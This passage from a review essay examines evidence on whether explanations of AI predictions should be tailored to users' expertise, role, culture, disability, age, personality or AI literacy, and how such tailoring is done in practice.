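Expertise is the best-studied group difference, but not all the findings support giving each group a different explanation. *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021) compared how lay people and experts understood visual and written explanations of a model's predictions. Lay people preferred the visual explanations but did significantly worse with them. A designer who followed their preference would therefore have given them the explanations they understood less well.

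The researchers then combined the visual and written versions into one explanation that all the groups could use. It improved understanding compared with the visual version alone, particularly among lay people, and so reduced the earlier difference between the groups.

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, looked at how a background in AI affects people's impressions. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 crowd workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. In a set of videos, three robots made exactly the same moves, sometimes successfully and sometimes not, and differed only in how they explained them:

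- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- One only stated its moves, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed the numbers that determined its choice, which estimate how useful each available move is. The numbers had no labels.

Students and crowd workers ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Both groups tended to give the top rank to the robot that gave reasons, with no significant difference between them. But the crowd workers' odds of giving a higher ranking were about twice the students' for the robot that only stated its moves, and about half the students' for the robot that displayed numbers.

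The students found the numbers harder to understand than plain statements of the moves, but thought the robot that displayed numbers was more intelligent. They had no basis for this, because the robots behaved identically and nobody could tell which number belonged to which move. The crowd workers also trusted the numbers too much. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier paper on the same study, some of them thought the robot must be intelligent precisely because they couldn't understand it. Ehsan and colleagues consider the students more prone to this kind of overtrust, so training in AI did not protect the students from it.

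Tailoring the explanations to these rankings would make people with an AI background more likely to get raw numbers, which they couldn't use and trusted too much. Giving everyone the reasons would match both groups' first choice, but the reasons may not describe how the robot chose its moves. The numbers determined the moves, and a language model produced the reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud.

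The experiment measured only impressions, and didn't ask participants to predict a robot's next move or decide when to overrule it. The groups were similar in age and education, but one was made up of students at a single university and the other of paid crowd workers, so AI knowledge may not fully explain why their impressions differed.

Experts can also get more out of the same information. Ehsan and colleagues describe earlier fieldwork in which business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge it good or bad, while data scientists thought about which kinds of error lay behind the score. A data scientist who hears that the lender's model is right 85 per cent of the time will ask whether the other 15 per cent are bad loans or unfair refusals, a question a manager may not think to ask. Reporting the two kinds of error separately to both of them could solve this.

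The newest comparison, *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), had only ten novices and ten machine-learning experts. They all tried three kinds of explanation added to DashAI, a tool for building models without programming. One shows how the prediction changes as a single input changes, another ranks inputs by how much the model's performance drops when their values are shuffled, and the third is a version of SHAP. Novices were somewhat more satisfied and reported more trust, while experts more often found the explanations incomplete or short on detail.

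Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations should adapt to the user's expertise, but their results hardly support this. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), and the items on their trust questionnaire were not very consistent with each other. They also reported task success only for all 20 people together. Four people failed to produce and interpret the SHAP explanation, so the novices' success rate on that task could be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent, and we can't tell whether the satisfied novices understood what they saw. Because both groups used the same explanations, the study also couldn't show that different ones would have served them better.

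### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians are a useful test of whether to tailor explanations by professional role, because researchers have interviewed them in some detail. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a system that gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate.

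The clinicians wanted explanations only some of the time. Six said the need depended on how complicated the patient or the decision was. One nurse thought a recommendation about which bed to use needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia that might be confused with another lung disease. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. These answers suggest that the same nurse may want an explanation for one patient or decision but not another, which a system that tailored explanations only by role would miss.

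Rahman and colleagues also conclude that junior staff benefit more from explanations and that explanations matter less as clinicians gain experience. This is plausible, because a senior doctor can compare an alert with hundreds of earlier patients, while a junior one may use the explanation to learn what to look for. But only two of the 14 participants said the need for explanations depended on experience, and the quoted remark came from a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues. Only three participants had less than ten years' experience. The researchers also interviewed each participant only once, so they recorded what clinicians expected to happen over time and couldn't observe whether anyone's interest in explanations declined.

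Junior staff might not use explanations better than senior staff, even if they want them more. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said or implied that they trust a system more when it agrees with their own thinking. An experienced doctor's thinking is a reasonable check on an alert, though it can also mislead. A new doctor has less to check against and might accept a plausible explanation of a false alarm. The study couldn't test this, because the researchers chose only cases where the system's prediction was correct.

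In those cases, the researchers showed participants two explanations of the same prediction that listed different factors or ranked them differently. For one patient, the main factor in the first explanation matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and none of the factors in the second did. The clinicians weren't very worried by this as long as the prediction was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. That may be sensible for a bedside alert, but a loan applicant given the wrong reasons has no similar check and might spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

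Clinicians in the same field can agree on which explanations they prefer. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German healthcare professionals, most of them cardiologists, three explanations of a model's prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Twelve ranked a SHAP chart first. Counterfactuals came second on average, and ten ranked a rule-based explanation last, often because it included things they considered obvious.

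This is decent evidence of a shared preference, but the chart also confused the most people. Seven of the 15 had some trouble with it, such as not knowing what a SHAP value was, compared with six for the counterfactuals and four for the rule. A short introduction cleared up much of the confusion over the chart. Some participants misread the counterfactuals as a sequence of steps instead of separate possibilities. Counterfactuals carry an extra danger in medicine, because changing a blood value can change the model's prediction without treating the disease, whereas a loan applicant who lowers their debt ratio does get a higher score.

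Haas and colleagues did not measure whether any of the explanations improved decisions, and every participant saw the same patient. Despite the strong preference for SHAP, they conclude that no single method meets clinicians' needs, and suggest a quick overview with optional detail, which would be one layered explanation that all cardiologists could share. Participants also asked for better information that would fit into any format, including the normal range for each blood value and how the values had changed over time.

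"Clinician" may be too broad a group. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) describes its 16 participants as HIV care clinicians, but they had nine different jobs, including physician, pharmacist, social worker, case manager and medical assistant. They tried a prototype that predicted a patient's risk of treatment failure and explained it with LIME. They used familiar clinical measures to make sense of the predictions, but stressed that social conditions were central to how they judged risk themselves. A pharmacist who sees a high risk might consider changing a drug, while a case manager might find out whether the patient can get to the clinic. Different explanations could plausibly help them because they would respond to the same prediction in different ways. The study had only one to four people in each job, so it can't show whether different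 explanations would help.

Some needs that seem specific to one user group may come from a fault in the design. The prototype by Wu and colleagues labelled a patient's visits with numbers instead of dates, which they think may have lowered its explainability ratings. Adding dates would help both the pharmacist and the case manager.

### Countries that researchers seldom sample

The studies of clinicians took place in Australia, Germany and the United States, and the robot experiment recruited only people in the United States. Such samples are typical. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) analysed 206 user studies of explainable AI published between 2012 and July 2022. They counted samples as WEIRD if the participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population.

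Ninety-nine of the studies did not report where their participants came from. Among the other 107:

- 87 sampled only WEIRD populations
- 11 had mixed samples
- 9 sampled only non-WEIRD populations.

Of the 107 studies that reported where their participants came from, 53 included the United States and 13 included the United Kingdom, the next most common country. The share of all 206 studies that sampled only WEIRD populations could be anywhere from 42 per cent, if none of the other 99 did, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

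Peters and Carman found that 75 of the 107 papers went beyond the people studied and made at least one claim about people, users or some other group in general. The share was 72 per cent among papers with only WEIRD samples and 64 per cent among those with mixed samples, so papers with broader samples did not generalise more often. The measure is strict, since one sentence such as "users prefer X" was enough to count a paper as overgeneralising, even if its authors were careful elsewhere. Still, in 193 of the 206 papers, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results. Of the 34 reviews that Peters and Carman examined, 28 did not mention cultural differences in what people need from explanations.

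These counts show that researchers know little about most of the world's population, but not that people in different cultures need different explanations. For evidence of that, Peters and Carman draw on psychological research into how people explain human behaviour. In countries such as the United States, people tended to cite a person's character, beliefs or wishes. In countries such as India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China, they more often cited circumstances, roles and social norms. For example, they might explain a bank robbery by the robber's economic hardship rather than his greed.

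The two researchers suspect that many explanations of AI suit the first way of thinking better. Their example is a learning app that tells a pupil it "thinks" an exercise matches the pupil's level. The app could instead point outside the system by saying that the exercise suited most other users at that level. Of the 206 studies, 183 tested explanations based on a model's internal workings, seven considered external factors such as social rules, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds.

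The analogy between people and models isn't exact. Attributing a loan refusal to a low income and a high debt ratio describes the model's internal workings, so Peters and Carman would class the explanation as internal. But income and debt are also the applicant's economic circumstances, which the psychologists counted as external when people explained a robbery. So it isn't obvious which culture the lender's explanation should suit. The alternative wording for the learning app also makes a different factual claim. If the app never compared the pupil with other users, that wording would be unfaithful even if it sounded natural.

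Peters and Carman say they are proposing experiments, not reporting a known effect. They also warn that dividing the world into individualist and collectivist cultures can stereotype people, since people within a country differ a great deal. They recommend recording characteristics such as each participant's nationality, country of residence, home language and attitudes, and checking which best predicts responses. A lender that chose an explanation by an applicant's nationality would be acting on much weaker evidence than such a study would provide, and might be discriminating.

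A good cross-cultural experiment would give people in each country the same two explanations and measure how well they judge the system's outputs. It would also need careful translation and, if it measured trust, a questionnaire that measures trust the same way in each language (measurement invariance).

### Disability, language and age

The case for giving different explanations to people with disabilities, people who read with difficulty, children and older adults rests mostly on design proposals, some of which hardly need an experiment to support them. A blind applicant can't use a chart of attributions that exists only as a picture, so the lender has to provide the figures as text that a screen reader can speak. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used international standard, already call for text alternatives to images and for designs that don't depend on colour alone.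 Ten of the professionals interviewed by Haas and colleagues praised how the SHAP chart presented information with coloured bars, and three of the people interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted colour coding such as traffic lights. Such designs would also need words for readers who can't tell red from green.

An accessible explanation may still be harder for some people to understand. Someone looking at a chart can compare all the bars at once, while someone listening to a list has to remember the earlier figures. Putting the largest attribution first might help. Researchers could test this by giving blind applicants lists with and without that ordering, then comparing their answers with those of sighted applicants who saw the chart.

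Saliency maps are harder to convert into words for blind users. Someone has to describe the highlighted part of an X-ray, for example as "the lower left lung", and in doing so decides what the highlighted area contains. If the model was responding to a label printed on the image, the description could omit the label. A blind user would then get a less faithful explanation than a sighted user, even though both seem to have the same information.

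For people with cognitive disabilities, designers can use short sentences, familiar words and one reason at a time. The applicant's three attributions could appear on separate screens, starting with the debt ratio. Simplifying the format shouldn't mean leaving out reasons. Needs also vary widely within this group. Someone with dyslexia may understand what a debt ratio is but want the text read aloud, while someone with memory problems may need a page to keep.

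Low literacy and reading in a second language raise different problems from lack of expertise. An accountant who has just moved to a country may know what a debt ratio is but struggle with "if your debt ratio had been 18 per cent, we would have approved your application". The lender could instead write, "With your income and your years in work, you need a debt ratio of 18 per cent or less." That says nearly the same thing without the difficult grammar, and native speakers would probably find it easier too. Translation is a clearer case for tailoring, because a letter in Polish helps only people who read Polish. The translated letter should give the same reasons as the original.

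Children need explanations that assume less knowledge, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires clear and plain language, especially for information addressed to a child. But designers can't tell from a child's age whether an example, a reason or a counterfactual will work best, so they would have to test them with children of that age. They would also have to check whether a friendly tone makes children believe advice they should question.

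Age is difficult to study in adults because it is tied to other differences, such as experience. In the interviews by Rahman and colleagues, five of the 14 clinicians mentioned age or experience as an influence on trust, and a senior nurse thought that younger colleagues were less frightened of AI. Younger clinicians also have less clinical experience to compare the system with, so either their age or their inexperience could be the reason. Haas and colleagues interviewed people aged 27 to 69, but 15 participants are too few to separate age from experience. The experiment by Ehsan and colleagues included nobody over 25.

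*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender and educational background also affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust a system. Like much of the evidence about groups, this concerns preferences and attitudes, and a lender can't tell from it which explanation would help a particular 70-year-old. A visible button for larger text or a spoken version would let that person choose.

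## Whether personal traits change how well an explanation works

Personalisation often uses traits such as curiosity or a fondness for hard problems to predict which explanation will work best for each person. This can succeed only if the best explanation differs between people and designers can tell which one each person needs.

### What a trait has to do to justify tailoring

Suppose half of a lender's applicants are novices in finance and half are experts, and the lender can send a short or a detailed explanation. The table gives average scores out of 100 on a test of understanding. Novices score the same with either explanation, but experts' scores differ between the two.

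| | Short explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70 | 60 |
| Experts, case A | 85 | 80 |
| Experts, case B | 75 | 85 |

In case A, the short explanation is better by 10 points for novices and by 5 for experts, so everyone should get it despite the interaction effect. In case B, novices do better with the short explanation and experts with the detailed one. The average is 72.5 if the lender sends everyone the same explanation, whichever it picks, and 77.5 if it sends each group the one that works better for them.

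That 5-point gain assumes the lender sorts everyone correctly. If it sorted everyone wrongly, the average would fall to 67.5. If it sorts each person correctly with probability p, then:

gain over a uniform explanation = 10 × (p − 0.5)

The gain is 3 points if the lender picks the better explanation for people 80 per cent of the time, and nothing if it does so half the time. A trait that only weakly predicts the better explanation would add very little. For example, suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with how well the detailed explanation suits people, and both follow a bell curve. If the lender splits people at the trait's median, it will sort about 60 per cent of them correctly, and the gain would be about 1 point.

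Tailoring is even harder to justify when one group is much larger. If 90 per cent of applicants are novices, giving everyone the short explanation produces an average of 70.5, and perfect tailoring 71.5. A lender that sorts 80 per cent of people correctly would average only 69.5, which is worse than not tailoring at all. Tailoring would help only if the lender sorted more than 90 per cent correctly, because assuming that everyone is a novice would already be right 90 per cent of the time.

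To find out whether a trait can justify tailoring, researchers need to randomly assign people different explanations and check whether the best one depends on the trait. Most studies have used weaker tests, apart from a few trials of personalised explanations.

### Age, experience and personality

For *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check a model that flags toxic internet comments. Each person had 20 minutes to review as many of 100 comments as they could. LIME highlighted the ten most important words in each comment, and a bar chart showed their weights. In one comment about political correctness, "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants could correct the model's label or change the weight of a word.

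The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, self-rated experience with AI and "Big Five" personality traits (openness to new ideas, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then tested whether these characteristics predicted how much people engaged with the explanations and trusted the system, how well they thought they understood it, and their score on a quiz about it.

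The characteristics predicted very little, and none of the models of trust or engagement was statistically significant. Quiz scores, out of 15, were on average about 1.1 points lower for someone 20 years older and about 0.5 points lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11 per cent of the variation in quiz scores (adjusted R² = 0.111). A model with all eight characteristics also predicted how well people thought they understood the system, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

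The openness result is strange, since one might expect curious people to learn more about the system. Nimmo and colleagues suspect a measurement error, because their ten-item personality questionnaire is known to be less reliable for openness. The result could also be due to chance. Eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 possible relationships, and one or two would pass a 5 per cent significance threshold even if none were real. The evidence for age is stronger (p < 0.001 in one of the models).

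Nimmo and colleagues suggest that lay users may be more alike than different, and that personalising explanations by fine-grained traits could be a "rabbit hole". The warning is reasonable, but their experiment can't show whether tailoring works, because everyone saw the same kind of explanation. Suppose curious and incurious people both score 70 for understanding with word weights, but examples of similar comments would raise the curious to 80 and lower the incurious to 60. A study using only word weights would find no link between curiosity and understanding, even though tailoring would help the curious.

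Older people did worse with word weights, but they might have done worse with any explanation, especially as the quiz also covered how to use the interface. A clearer screen might help people of all ages equally. The sample also included few people who knew much about AI, with an average self-rating for experience of about 3 out of 10, so the lack of an effect from experience is weak evidence about specialists.

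Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, varied only the tone of the explanations. Participants first saw neutral explanations and then ones in a randomly assigned tone, such as formal, humorous or authoritative. When people were forming opinions on controversial topics, such as whether children should get homework, tone affected their decisions regardless of age, gender or personality. When they were rating films or predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, the effect depended on personal traits, with older people more influenced by tone.

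This is evidence that personal traits can change an explanation's effect, but a different tone doesn't give people better reasons. If an authoritative tone sways older people more, that is an argument for using a neutral tone with them rather than choosing the most persuasive tone for each person.

### Decision styles and preferences

Ahn and Alikhani could better test whether different people prefer different explanations, because every participant ranked all six styles. The final sample was 698 people in the United States. Each read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a delay predicted by a driving app, a good or bad medical result, or a good or bad film recommendation.

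On average, people ranked the complete list of causes highest for trust, usefulness and understandability. But for the refused loan, the most popular styles were the counterfactual and a comparison with someone who got a loan. For the delay, a comparison with the user's usual journey did about as well as the complete list.

Personal characteristics made much less difference. The researchers measured decision-making styles, such as rational (searching thoroughly for information), intuitive or avoidant, and used structural equation modelling to estimate the strength of each link in a chain of influences. A coefficient of 0.14 means that a one-standard-deviation difference in one factor goes with a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in the next.

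Younger people tended to be more avoidant (0.14), and avoidant people felt less able to make sense of the decision (−0.11). People who felt less able were slightly more likely to find counterfactuals understandable (−0.09), although the paper's text describes this last link the other way round. Multiplying the three coefficients gives an effect of about 0.001 standard deviations, so a lender would learn practically nothing from an applicant's age through these links.

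Some links were more direct, such as people with more education finding the complete list more understandable. But the strongest predictor of what people valued was how much an explanation helped them make sense of the decision, and this had no significant link to any of the personal characteristics. A lender who knew someone's age, education and decision style would therefore be little better at guessing which explanation would make sense to them.

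These rankings still concern imaginary decisions and don't test understanding. When participants gave reasons for their rankings, 135 mentioned particular factors they thought did or didn't matter, such as income in the loan scenario. People seem to like explanations that match what they already believe. A lender that tailored its letters to this preference could confirm applicants' misconceptions.

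Other researchers have grouped people by their preferences instead of testing one trait at a time. *Understanding User Preferences for Interaction Styles in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) divides 139 people into five groups according to what they value in a chatbot that makes recommendations. One group rated the importance of explanations 4.62 on average and another rated it 3.11, while the other three averaged between 3.51 and 3.71. The gap between the highest and lowest groups may have more to do with general enthusiasm, or with how people fill in questionnaires, than with explanations, because the highest group gave every quality of the chatbot an average of at least 4.41 and the lowest gave none more than 3.33.

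In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, people who liked short explanations that offered a solution preferred counterfactuals, and people who liked longer ones that gave reasons preferred causal explanations. These two measures come close to capturing the same preference, but the result suggests that designers could ask users which explanations they like instead of giving them a personality test.

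### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A questionnaire measures it by asking people how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. It is a natural trait to tailor explanations to, because people who dislike mental effort might skip a long explanation and just accept the AI's answer.

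Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, used loan applications to test whether personal traits change how well an explanation works. After a practice round, 288 people each approved or rejected eight applications, earning a small bonus for every correct decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six conditions: no AI, an AI prediction without an explanation, or a prediction with similar applications, SHAP attributions, a rule or counterfactuals.

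Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were not significantly more accurate than those with a low one (p = 0.78), and they didn't find the task significantly easier (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction and the figures for its confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to rank the explanation last.

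These results make a large overall difference in accuracy unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Given the margin of error, people with a high need for cognition could have been anywhere from about 4 percentage points less accurate to 6 points more accurate. The task may also have been too hard for the trait to matter. Participants made the right decision only about 52 per cent of the time, although they could have reached 62.5 per cent by always following the AI.

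Cau and Spano also didn't report whether different explanations suited people with high and low need for cognition. Rules may have worked better for people who dislike mental effort and counterfactuals for people who enjoy it, which could still give the two groups the same average. The experiment included the right conditions to test this, but each had only about 48 people, so splitting them by need for cognition would have left groups of about 24.

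Earlier results reviewed by Cau and Spano are mixed. In 2019, Millecamp and colleagues studied people making playlists with a music recommender. Explanations raised confidence among people with a low need for cognition and lowered it among those with a high need. This reversal could justify tailoring, although confidence in a playlist doesn't measure its quality. In a follow-up a year later, they found that need for cognition had no effect on how people perceived explanations. People had to open the explanations themselves in the first study but always saw them in the second, so the trait may have mattered only when people could choose whether to see an explanation.

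In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina found that people with a high need for cognition learned more about nutrition from explanations that came without a recommendation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that need for cognition affected overreliance when people solved difficult mazes with an AI. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks get more complex. This could explain the loan and maze results, but nobody in these studies varied the complexity to test it.

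In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, had no significant effect on how often they used AI for a task (p = 0.50), while people with more positive attitudes to AI used it more. If the same is true of how well explanations work, designers might learn more by asking users what they think of AI than by asking whether they enjoy thinking. But attitudes can change with experience, so designers would have to ask repeatedly.

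### AI literacy

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, came closer to testing whether the best explanation depends on the user. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Each manager saw it first without an explanation and then with one of three randomly assigned types: a list of important features, counterfactuals, or a description of the model's general criteria.

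After each version, the managers judged five statements about the dashboard, such as whether the second-placed applicant had more suitable skills. They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell", so someone guessing at random would get about 1.7 of the five right. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after adding each explanation, grouped by how highly the managers rated their own AI literacy.

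| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Model criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Listing the important features significantly helped only managers with high literacy. Counterfactuals significantly harmed only those with low literacy, and the model criteria harmed everyone. Kalff and Simbeck conclude that explanations must be tailored to users' expertise.

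But the table is weaker evidence for tailoring than it looks. Of the explanation styles, the important features gave the highest final score in all three groups, so an employer that wanted to explain the ranking should choose that style for everyone. The only possible reason to tailor is that managers with low literacy did slightly better with no explanation. The average across the sample would be about 2.98 correct answers if everyone got the important features, and about 3.03 if the employer withheld them from the low-literacy group. That gain of 0.05 correct answers depends on the low-literacy group's fall from 2.70 to 2.48, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

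The large improvement among managers with high literacy is also doubtful. They started at 1.98, while high-literacy managers in the other two conditions scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same dashboard. If that low starting score was due to chance, it would probably have risen on the second attempt anyway. The score surprised the researchers. They also tested each literacy group separately and didn't report a formal test of whether the effects differed between groups, the same weakness as in the X-ray study's comparison of radiologists with other physicians.

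It's also unclear what the literacy scale measured. On the dashboard without explanations, managers who rated their literacy high answered fewer questions correctly than those who rated it low. Kalff and Simbeck suspect the first group was overconfident. An employer that used such a questionnaire to assign explanations might be sorting people by how confident they are.

*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) tested people's knowledge of AI and found no significant evidence that this knowledge changed how an explanation affected their view of an AI assistant's intelligence (p = 0.231). This result doesn't support tailoring explanations by AI literacy, though perceived intelligence is not the same as understanding.

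Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, looked at experience instead. They showed 128 people charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, with and without an explanation written by a language model. On five-point scales, the written explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and of their trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

In formal tests, the effect of experience on these gains depended on the kind of experience. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained more understanding and trust than people who often used them, but people who often used AI in everyday life gained more trust than people who rarely did. A designer who asked users only how experienced they were with AI could therefore mispredict which users would gain more.

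The rating scale may explain part of the first result. Frequent users of explanation tools gave higher ratings overall, so their ratings had less room to rise before reaching the maximum of 5. As in case A, a smaller gain is no reason to withhold the text.

People who feel they have gained the most may also be the easiest to mislead. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations were very convincing to people without AI experience, but produced as much unwanted trust as warranted trust. People with experience were more sceptical, though the researchers couldn't tell whether they interpreted the explanations better or doubted everything more. Novices might benefit from a different kind of explanation if the difference is in interpretation, but more from a reminder that the AI can be wrong if it is in general scepticism.

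### Why the results conflict

Most of these studies were too small to settle the question. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is harder to measure than an explanation's overall effect. In an experiment with two explanations and two equal groups of people, its standard error is twice as large, so researchers need four times as many participants to detect an interaction of the same size.

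Haag's meta-analysis estimated that adding explanations to AI advice had an average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations. A simple experiment that measures each person once would need about 3,900 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit that small. It would need about 15,500 to detect an equally large difference in benefit between two groups. Measuring each person several times reduces the number needed, and some differences between groups may be much larger. But with samples of 128 to 698 people, researchers will miss most modest differences and tend to overestimate those they find.

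Missing a small interaction may not matter much in practice, because tailoring to an interaction too small to detect with several hundred people probably won't help much. With two equal groups, even perfect tailoring improves on the best single explanation by at most a quarter of the interaction. In case B, the detailed explanation is 10 points worse for novices and 10 points better for experts, so the interaction is 20 points and tailoring gains 5.

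Researchers tend to test many traits at once, partly because, as Nimmo and colleagues point out, age, gender and personality are easy to collect. In ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 per cent. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about errors in AI health advice, reports ten such tests. Three were significant, including one involving need for cognition (p = 0.019). A strict correction for ten tests would lower the threshold to 0.005, leaving only the effect of AI literacy on people's confidence in their decisions (p = 0.001). *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* also reports ten tests. One was significant after correction, but it didn't involve the explanation.

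Controlling for a trait doesn't test whether it changes an explanation's effect. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values chose to rely on an AI's house-price estimates more often than people who saw no explanation. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and experience, so differences in these traits between the groups probably didn't cause it. But the explanations may still have worked better for some ages than for others.

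Some of the conflict comes from studies measuring different things. The managers in Kalff and Simbeck's study rated the dashboard higher when it described the model's criteria (3.11, up from 2.85), but they understood it less well. Cau and Spano found roughly the reverse. Their participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP attributions, but there was some evidence that counterfactuals improved their accuracy (p = 0.015, which missed the study's stricter threshold of 0.01). People's opinions of an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to what helps them, as they were for the lay readers in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

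The situation may also matter more than the person. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, people preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. *From Facts to Foils* reports that people tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation. In the house-price study, counterfactuals with ranges no longer made a significant difference to reliance when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

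None of these studies allows a fair comparison of the size of personal and situational effects. Ahn and Alikhani included both in their models, but the direct effects of the scenario that they describe were also small, at around 0.11 or 0.12. Still, a designer can observe the situation much more easily than someone's personality. For example, a lender already knows whether it has just refused a loan.

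## How explanations are tailored in practice

Some methods of tailoring explanations start with a personality test, but others need only the user's role or let users choose for themselves. The most ambitious methods keep a record of each user and update it. Using more information can make an explanation fit a person more closely, but it also creates more ways to get that person wrong.

### Fixed versions for each role

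The simplest method is for designers to prepare one version of an explanation for each role in advance, so the system only has to look up the user's role. IBM's web demonstration, which has separate explanations for data scientists, loan officers and bank customers, works roughly like this.

These versions are easy to audit because someone can read every template before customers see it. The lender also doesn't need to collect extra data about people.

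The main weakness is that designers may have only a vague idea of who is in each group. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on the screens through which people see and use explanations. The intended users were domain experts in 48 cases, non-experts in 38 and AI experts in 22. In another 21 cases, the papers didn't specify the users.

A fixed version also doesn't adapt when a user's purpose changes, as when an officer finishes assessing an application and has to phone the applicant. And the lender has to keep the versions consistent. If it changed the weight of the debt ratio from −0.6 to −0.8 and updated only the officers' screen, applicants would get explanations based on the old weight.

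### Letting users choose

An interactive explanation doesn't need information about users in advance, because they show what they want by clicking or asking. Cappuccio and colleagues found 95 interactive interfaces and 47 non-interactive ones. The lender's first screen might give the decision and the main reason, and show the rest when the applicant clicks. An applicant could also enter a debt ratio of 25 per cent and see the score rise from 38 to 41, which would still mean a refusal. The model itself calculates the new score, so the applicant's choices affect which facts they see but not whether those facts are true.

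The guidelines that Cappuccio and colleagues collected favour this approach, recommending several levels of detail, "what if" tools and control over the explanation. But the evidence behind such guidelines is often about people's impressions. The reviewed studies measured trust 33 times and task performance only 14 times.

Interactive explanations fail when people don't know what to ask or don't bother to ask. An applicant who has never heard of a debt ratio is unlikely to experiment with one, and participants in Kim and colleagues' study mostly ignored the links they were given. The first screen therefore matters a great deal, because many users won't go past it.

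Some tools let users change how the system calculates the explanation. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one for language models. Attribution methods often score each word of a text separately, but a single word may mean little. CafGa's users can start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then select phrases to score as units. The tool removes different combinations of these units and gets ten answers from the model for each altered text. It records how often the answers meet a condition, such as containing "no", and fits a weighted linear formula to estimate each unit's contribution.

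In one example, a model correctly advised against recommending a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the two relevant ones, but didn't show whether the answer depended on tartare being the only dish. The user then separated the key phrases, and the new scores showed that these phrases had strongly influenced the answer.

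Users could keep regrouping the text until they got the explanation they expected, so CafGa includes a faithfulness test. It deletes the highest-scoring units first and measures how quickly the model's answer changes. Then it starts with no text, adds the same units back, and measures how quickly the original answer returns. In the restaurant example, the faithfulness score rose from 0.77 for sentences to 0.96 for the user's own phrases.

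Boyle and colleagues had ten people create explanations with the tool. Four machine-learning specialists then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. They found the human-made ones most helpful in 64 per cent of comparisons, against 28 and 8 per cent for the automatic ones. This suggests that people divide text more sensibly than the automatic methods. But the specialists judged explanations made by other people, so the result doesn't show that people benefit from tailoring explanations to themselves.

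The novices, who might most need help, also found the tool harder to use. On a seven-point scale, the four novices rated its ease of use at 3.0 on average, compared with 5.0 for the six participants with machine-learning experience. The novices rated it slightly more helpful for understanding the model (6.3 against 5.8), but four people are too few for that difference to mean much.

### Choosing from a model of the user

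A system can also estimate what someone already knows and explain only the rest. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for household robots and other systems that deal with the same person repeatedly. In its example, a robot puts a birthday cake on the patio, and the robot's owner asks why. The owner knows that the cake has to stay cool but expected it to be in the fridge. They may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that the patio is cold today. Or they may know both and still think the patio is the wrong place for it.

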